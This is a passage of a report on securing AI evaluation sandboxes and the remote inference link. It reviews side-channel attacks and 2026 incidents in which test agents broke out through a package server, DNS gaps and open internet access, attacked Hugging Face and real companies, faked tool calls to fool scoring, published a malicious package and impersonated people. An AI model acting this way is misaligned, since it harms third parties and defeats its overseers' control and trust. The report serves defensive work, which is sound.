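| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | Unsafe deserialization | 9.8 | Internal messaging, if exposed | Patch of 8 April 2026 | vuln.today |
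| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Unsafe deserialization | 9.1 | Internal messaging, if exposed | Patch available | Action1 |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 | Out-of-bounds write | 8.1 | Requests to the server itself | Patch of 4 August 2025 | TechRadar |

The flaws on record were found by security researchers, not by agents under test. For comparison, OpenAI says that agents in its July 2026 incident communicated through a shared package server. But agents are getting better at finding flaws. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's red-teaming agents (models it set to attack its own defenses).

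The disclosures also cover mostly open-source software. Outsiders can't inspect the engines that developers of closed models run privately, so the small number of published flaws in those engines is weak evidence that they are safer.

### Caches shared between customers

With prompt caching, the first token arrives sooner when a new prompt begins with the same text as a cached one. If customers share a cache, a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

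In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that should have been cached with those for new random prompts, and counted a provider as caching only if the difference was far too large to be chance. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for a model that converts text into numerical representations for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, as both companies documented.

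The attackers were human researchers using the normal API with ordinary accounts. They could check whether somebody had sent a text they already suspected, but could not in practice reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece. An outsider who already had a copy of an evaluator's secret test prompt might therefore confirm its use. Gu and colleagues also inferred an undisclosed fact about the design of OpenAI's search model, so timing can reveal information about the developer as well as the customers.

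Gu and colleagues reported the problem to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. Giving each user a separate cache would fully prevent these leaks between customers. An agent evaluation should still keep most of the benefit of caching, because most of the repetition in its requests comes from successive turns of the same run. In the worked case, different runs would mainly share their opening instructions and tool list.

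### What an encrypted reply reveals

Encryption hides the words of a reply on its way back to the scaffold, but not their length. In the usual encryption for web traffic, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

When a server streams a reply token by token, anyone watching the network can see the packet sizes and the pauses between packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone.

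McDonald and Bar Or measured the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and Google's models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%.

How well the attack would work in real surveillance is less certain. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one, an observer could find 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. Their test set is too small to establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, the classifier would raise two or three false alarms for every relevant conversation, and most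 of the conversations it flagged would be unrelated. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution, though they expect more data and longer conversations to make the attack stronger.

McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defenses in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not answer. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and they think that is probably enough to make the current attack impractical. Sending tokens in groups of five or inserting dummy packets had effects of similar size on GPT-4o mini, one of the models on which the defenses worked least well. Dummy packets also doubled or tripled the traffic.

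The researchers acted as a passive observer, such as an internet provider, who needs neither an API account nor access to the server's internal network. A sealed agent cannot watch the link from outside, so this attack threatens the evaluator's confidentiality more than containment. An evaluation has no reader waiting for words to appear, so the scaffold can request each reply in one piece. The observer would then see only the reply's total size and how long it took, which still reveals something, but much less.

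### Model output as untrusted input

Several programs outside the sandbox handle the model's text, including the tool-call parser, the logger, the scoring code and the viewer staff use to read transcripts. If one of these had a flaw like those in the serving engines, a model's reply could trigger it on a machine with credentials and network access that the sandbox lacks.

A scaffold also cannot rely on replies to comply with the request. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so in the second round, and the researchers never executed the calls. They recommend enforcing tool permissions in the client's own software.

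Fu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode replies that a router had altered to include malicious actions. Without extra defenses, none of the agents blocked any of these actions. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model each helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack. Although the attacker in this experiment was a router that the researchers controlled, the result is also relevant to a hostile model, because the scaffold receives the same kind of text in both cases and can't distinguish the router's text from the model's.

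Safe data formats remove some of the risk. CERT/CC recommends that serving engines replace pickle with formats such as JSON, and the same advice applies to any program that reads a model's output. An evaluator can also parse replies in a separate process with no credentials or network access, which limits the damage from a flaw in the parser.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-generated code and for software "that could be compromised while processing model outputs". OpenAI gives no examples, but read literally, the rule covers scaffolds, scoring programs and the automated monitors that read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI also added network controls designed so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to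 other internal networks. The work was expensive and delayed research, and many workloads involving its Astra model were still paused when the post appeared.

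## How evaluation agents reached outside systems in 2026

Agents under test reached other people's computers several times in 2026, in different ways. At OpenAI in July, agents exploited flaws in a package server. A mistake left test environments built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, connected to the internet. In September, another OpenAI agent got out through a gap in DNS filtering. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents in the Irregular and UK AISI cases had no barrier to get past, so those cases are better evidence of how agents behave online than of how well they can escape.

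### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI's research containers had no direct internet access, but many tasks require an agent to install software. OpenAI therefore hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, to fetch packages from public sources for the agents. Some workloads could also load web pages through a second service, WebCache. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes flaws in Artifactory as the agents' "principal egress path to the public internet".

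The first signs came during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not download. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent looking for a missing protein database left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory login, so they could do this without exploiting a software flaw.

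By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. They used a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a user make a server send requests that it should refuse. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit known software flaws. They saw that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

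By then, agents had obtained administrator rights on Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI found the intrusion the next day, rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and blocked the functions it knew were vulnerable. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, this time through a zero-day in Artifactory (a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about). According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board.

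On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection, but the agent got out through Artifactory, a permitted service, instead.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker process to administrator-level access in several server clusters. They ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used two staging posts: a stranger's account at an unnamed storage company and a customer's application running on the cloud service Modal.

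Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by staff of METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

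OpenAI's own alarm, about a different attack on its infrastructure, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs, agents gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted Artifactory and read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud store. An agent also solved its challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents.

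OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written-out reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, and an earlier page might not have helped, since responders did not act on an alert on 27 June. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

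Wijk and colleagues also blame impossible tasks. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, perhaps because its scoring did not check which flaw an agent had used, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by exploiting a different flaw.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit these answers, because they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program and turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of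 other ExploitGym runs. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed the main reason for the attack. Telling the agents how the scoring worked, or removing the impossible tasks, might have done more to prevent it.

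Some agents also broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executes the model's tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the faked calls were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. An agent that controls its sandbox can therefore falsify the data sent over the inference link without attacking the link itself.

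The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost exclusively at activity from 7 to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Their findings on motives and cooperation are the best available, but the account of how the agents got out of the network depends mostly on OpenAI.

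OpenAI, as quoted on the blog thezvi, has described another case in which an agent broke through a sandbox. The agent was told to post the results of a model-training experiment only on Slack, but the instructions of the public project it was working on called for results on GitHub, and the agent followed those instead. It took an hour to find a vulnerability in the sandbox, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up on that step.

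### Internet access left on by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environments. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and were told so in their prompt, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

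In each test, the agent had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. One fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop.

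In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package index. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

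In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. It was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but otherwise nobody seems to have noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, the day after it started its review. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity.

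The review also missed a case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), they included a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier, in January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real system. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other case of similar severity.

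The total of 141,006 runs includes those that could have had a connection, not just those that did, so the low rate of six in 141,006 is weak evidence of how often a Claude model with an open connection would attack a real target. Anthropic considers the July findings closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, although it also says Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of the behavior it wants. It thinks checking every internet path before the evaluations, and monitoring them live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

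Meta disclosed a similar case in which a model it was developing reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test.

### A gap in DNS filtering

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model contacted an external chatbot through a gap in the DNS filtering while working on a research question. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, adds that the agent was doing a search task, and that it had already used its built-in search tool and tried unsuccessfully to contact a search engine directly.

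OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was much faster than in July, but the response still depended on a person being available and deciding to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

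The incident had minor consequences compared with the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI rated it as less severe. OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers. But Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the incident showed the improvements OpenAI had made after July were insufficient. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

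DNS is easy to overlook as a route to the internet because it looks like a supporting service. A network that answers all lookups locally, as METR's "lockdown" does, should not have this gap.

### Internet access by design

In July, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. The agents had open internet access because they needed to download tools and because UK AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In these runs, virtual machines separated the agents from UK AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

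In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The percentages of runs with such actions, 21% and 3%, are only a rough guide to the models' tendencies because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

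In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

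GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less aggressive. OpenAI reports that the model used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public. As part of an attack on the simulated network, it also made a server inside the test environment reachable from the internet, which shows that an open connection can let traffic in as well as out. The attack failed, and OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

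On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for up to three days. UK AISI relied on general network monitoring and had no tool for tracking the agents' actions during the evaluation.

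Impossible tasks were also a cause here, but not the only one. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, agents went beyond the scope even though they had all the instructions they needed for the task. UK AISI had not told the agents to leave real people and outside systems alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training did not need such an instruction. It now requires a justification for granting internet access.

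### Smaller cases and gaps in the record

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further set of cases from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It obtained data that should have required a token or a fee.
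- It got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It left out names and many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, so it is hard to tell exactly what access each agent was supposed to have. The last group is the most relevant to sandbox design because the agent got more out of a tool it was already allowed to use, without needing a new connection.

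OpenAI has disclosed other cases. TechSpot lists agents that used developer keys found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and a model that published a researcher's GitHub credential while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the Australian authorities heard about it only in September.

The public record is probably incomplete. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw its agents' activity on a public wiki as another example of misbehavior it had already documented, so it did not put the case through the security process that had led it to quickly disclose the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such behavior, and that it is still notifying parties affected in less significant ways.

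### Whether the inference link was an exit

In the four main groups of cases, the agents reached outside systems through a neighboring service or through internet access that was already open. None of these public accounts describes an agent doing so through the inference link.

| Case | Connection the agents were meant to have | Way out | Who noticed first | Time until the evaluator or developer noticed |
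|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Package server, and WebCache for some workloads | Flaws in the package server | Hugging Face | 11.5 days after agents regained internet access |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | None to the internet | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, in later reviews | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three cases, about 7 months for the fourth |
| OpenAI, September | A built-in search tool | Gap in DNS filtering | OpenAI's monitoring system | 15 minutes |
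| UK AISI, July | Open internet | No barrier | UK AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |

The September case comes closest in one respect, because the agent sent questions to a language model, but that model was an outside chatbot it reached through DNS, not the server running the agent. In July, agents gained control of a large part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI's technical report mentions no access to inference servers or model weights.

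The risk to the inference link is extrapolated from similar components, and these incidents did not demonstrate it. The network rules allowed access to Artifactory, which many agents shared and which made requests on their behalf. A model gateway often has all three properties, and it also holds credentials. One of the flaws that agents exploited in Artifactory was unsafe deserialization, which researchers have also found repeatedly in serving engines. An agent that can find a new flaw of this kind in a package server could plausibly find one in a gateway or an inference server.

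The link to a model server also differs from a package server in ways that make it harder to use as an exit. A package server has to fetch files from many outside sources, whereas a model gateway can send everything to a few fixed addresses. If the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, the agent can't contact the gateway and can only influence the text the scaffold sends. The best direct evidence of weakness on the link is still UK AISI's OpenClaw experiment, in which the agent got around a credential proxy but did not get out of the sandbox.

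The lack of a known escape over the inference link is weak evidence that the link is secure. The agents in these incidents had easier options and would have had little reason to attack the connection that kept them running. As evaluators remove package servers, close DNS gaps and turn off internet access, the inference link may become the only connection left for a persistent agent with an impossible task to try.

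## Keeping inference remote over a single restricted connection

With a restricted remote link, the model stays on its developer's servers, and its API is the only outside connection the test environment has. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices that make this arrangement the default. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had attacked real systems from a partner's misconfigured environment. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices, and says it also follows them internally. They apply in full to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own scaffolds, sandboxes or agents. They do not apply to customers who use models with the safeguards on.

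This design is a natural baseline because it keeps the usual advantages of remote inference and changes little about how evaluators already work.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners

The network rule removes the routes out of the sandbox that agents used in 2026, which were a package server, a gap in DNS filtering and internet access that was already on. It also makes some tasks harder to set up. An agent can't download a missing package partway through, so the evaluator has to install all the necessary software in the sandbox beforehand. Some evaluations still need internet access. When one of these involves a pre-release model, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. The rule doesn't address weaknesses in the API or the software behind it.

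Partners should also keep API keys outside the environment. This protects the keys, but the agent may still be able to make calls through the component that adds them to requests, so that component needs its own limits.

The third requirement is to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic concluded from its July disclosures that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. A useful check of that layer sends real traffic from inside the sandbox and confirms that it is blocked, because reading the settings can miss failures. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026), a guide to isolating agents on Linux, describes two setups that failed without warning. One was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through, and the other disrupted the connections of users it should not have affected. A traffic test covers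 only the destinations the evaluator tries, and only at the time of the test. OpenAI warns that gaps can open when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, and recommends using attacking agents to test the boundaries continuously.

Before a series of runs, the tested model should look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It first analyzes the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance per run of finding a certain flaw, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, over 20 probing runs and 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%, over 500 evaluation runs. The real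 difference is probably smaller, because an agent told to escape should do better per run than one working on another task. If the model reports no escape, there may still be a way out that this model did not find in the time it had, or did not report.

Other practices address the agent's reasons for leaving the test environment. Impossible tasks contributed to the July incidents, so evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable, though this is hard for a task that nobody has solved yet. They should also specify the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and phrase the boundaries as instructions. In Anthropic's July cases, the prompt instead stated that there was no internet access, which may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

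Some evidence suggests that instructions help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when they ran with Codex's production scaffold and system prompt. The comparison changed the scaffold and prompt together, so it does not show how much the prompt contributed. Instructions also do not prevent an agent from acting against them. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government's cybersecurity site published in November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

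A monitor given the scope of the exercise should track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that blocks suspicious actions before the tool call runs. The classifier can miss some of these actions, so the network restrictions must still contain the agent when it does.

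### The broker

Anthropic's practices do not prescribe how to keep the key outside while letting model calls through. One way is to use a broker, a proxy that handles only model calls. METR's gateway and the host side of Inspect's bridge already do much of what a broker would do.

A broker sends requests to a single destination, unlike a general web proxy, which forwards them to many. For each call, it writes a new request using only the fields it recognizes, such as the messages, the list of tools and the maximum reply length. It enforces the evaluator's choice of model, adds the key and sends the new request to the provider. It should also refuse tools that run at the provider, links that the server would have to fetch, and API functions other than generating a reply (UK AISI's OpenClaw agent learned the most from a function that listed models). If the scaffold runs outside the sandbox,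 it writes the requests itself and the broker is a second check. If the scaffold runs inside, the broker is the main defense against requests that the agent writes.

All these checks concern the form of a request. The broker cannot tell whether the text in a well-formed message is harmless.

Limiting the size and rate of requests restricts how much an agent can do with a valid connection. The average request in the worked case is 160 KB. If the scaffold never shortened the history, 200 replies of 2 KB and 200 tool results of 3 KB would bring the last request to about 1 MB, so a cap of 1 MB per request and 250 requests per run would not disturb normal runs. An agent could still send out 250 MB per run under these caps, about eight times the average of 32 MB, so the evaluator may want to cap the total too.

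A limit on replies also helps protect the weights. All the replies in the worked case add up to 0.2 GB, whereas a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes 2,400 GB at one byte per parameter. Even if an attacker controlled the inference server and every reply contained nothing but weights, a full copy would take 12,000 evaluations of this size. But a password or key is so short that no workable limit would keep it out of a message.

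AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) describes two ways gateways like this can fail. A background task may still be able to call the model directly, so the network has to block every path to the model except the broker's. If a checking service times out or returns an error, the application may pass on unchecked replies, so it has to stop and log the failure. Stopping is the sensible default because an evaluator can usually repeat a stopped run.

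### Virtual machines and two network layers

The broker is useful only if the agent can't get around it. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host and the host's other containers, so a kernel flaw can expose them all. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of the package server's containers and take control of the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a micro-VM is a stripped-down virtual machine, light enough for each run to have its own. After the attack, OpenAI required micro-VMs for all workloads in the research container service where the agents had been running.

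Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and assigns pre-release models to attack that isolation. Virtual machines have flaws too, and OpenAI's red-teaming agents have escaped from hardened ones, so the network outside the sandbox has to restrict an agent that gets out.

OpenAI initially denied the research containers all outbound access. It deleted their private links to WebCache, the service for loading web pages, and removed the package server. It also added controls against creating internet-facing load balancers (services that distribute incoming traffic), because agents had created some in July and potentially exposed internal systems. By November, OpenAI was cutting its training clusters off from the internet through both network rules, which determine where a machine may send traffic, and cloud settings, which can determine whether a route to the internet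 exists.

A second layer adds much protection only if it does not fail together with the first. If each layer has a 1% chance of containing a usable gap and the gaps are independent, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000. But if a single administrator account controls both layers, an agent that gets into that account can open both. The July agents came close to this when they took over a cluster and used its cloud credentials to change what was reachable from the internet. OpenAI concluded that it had to prevent workloads and compromised services from modifying their own network boundaries. For an evaluator, this means that no machine the agent might take over, including the broker, should hold credentials that can change the network rules.

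An outside evaluator cannot close the network completely, because inference calls must reach the developer's API, so each layer needs one narrow exception. The inner layer lets the scaffold contact the broker, and the outer layer lets the broker contact the API. AI in Testing Daily's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) recommends testing any service on an allowlist by planting a fake secret and checking whether someone could misuse the service to expose it. It also recommends that permitted services require their own authorization, even for requests from the sandbox.

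### Stopping an agent by cutting off its replies

Remote inference lets the operator stop an agent from outside the sandbox. When the inference server rejects the agent's next request, the scaffold receives no new tool calls and the agent stops, even if it controls the whole sandbox. Shutting down the sandbox is less reliable because an agent that has escaped may already be running commands on other machines.

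According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system of the same name connects every inference workload in its research, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) that a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests inference, the inference engine checks its permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is working toward an immediate stop.

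The inference infrastructure enforces the halt, so OpenAI does not have to rely on each research job to shut itself down. This matters because an automatic shutdown failed in the September escape.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines reject requests until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't keep an agent running by disabling the system, but an accidental outage also stops legitimate research. 凤凰网 reports that this safeguard covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that OpenAI is extending it to the rest. OpenAI's customer-facing services have a separate, more centralized architecture with their own procedures for taking a model offline.

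Outside evaluators can stop their own runs by shutting down the broker or revoking its credential. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and emergency shutdown procedures tested in advance. The developer can also refuse requests at the server, so either organization can stop the agent without the other.

Detecting a problem usually takes longer than halting the model. At an assumed ten seconds per turn, an agent would take three or four more turns in 35 seconds. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false positive before they were expected to pause the activity. A run of 200 turns would take about 33 minutes at the same pace, so it could end before anyone decided to stop it. OpenAI's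 monitors now pause a run automatically if they find that the model has broken through a security boundary or reached the real internet.

Stopping the model does not remove what the agent has already set up. In July, one agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program keeps running after the model stops. In another run, a different model found key material left over from the earlier intrusion in the package server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. When OpenAI stopped the evaluation, its responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. After a halt, an evaluator should therefore discard the sandbox and inspect every service the sandbox could reach, which with a restricted link is mainly the broker.

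### What the arrangement costs

The engineering work is the hardest part to estimate, since nobody has published a figure for the link alone. OpenAI's pauses after the July attack give some idea of the disruption. It paused frontier inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

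Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and briefly paused its internal ones. In the spring, before it knew of the incidents, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Several UK AISI teams worked on new controls with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume, about two months after the incident that led to the pause.

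Most of this effort went into sandboxes, monitoring and general security. An evaluator who starts from existing tools and tests one model at a time would probably need far less effort. They would still have to check the configuration before each evaluation and have someone available to respond to alerts.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. An outside evaluator with black-box access can't run such detectors because it can't see the model's internals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the estimate reflects internal research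 and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so its company-wide overhead is unknown.

The replies themselves are easier to price. The worked case uses 100,000 × 40,000 = 4 billion input tokens and 100,000 × 500 = 50 million output tokens. If p is the price per million input tokens and q the price per million output tokens, the total is

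cost = 4,000p + 50q

The table uses $5 for p, $25 for q, and a tenth of the normal price for cached input. These are round numbers for illustration, not any provider's actual prices.

| Assumption | Input | Output | Total | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 | $42.50 |
| 90% of input cached | $3,800 | $1,250 | $5,050 | $10.10 |
| 90% cached, plus 20% for monitoring | $4,560 | $1,500 | $6,060 | $12.12 |

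The last row assumes that the evaluator pays for monitoring in proportion to the price of the replies.

Caching makes a fourfold difference here, so the broker has to rebuild the repeated part of each request in exactly the same way every time. Reordering the fields or inserting a timestamp near the start could make every request miss the cache.

### Routes that remain

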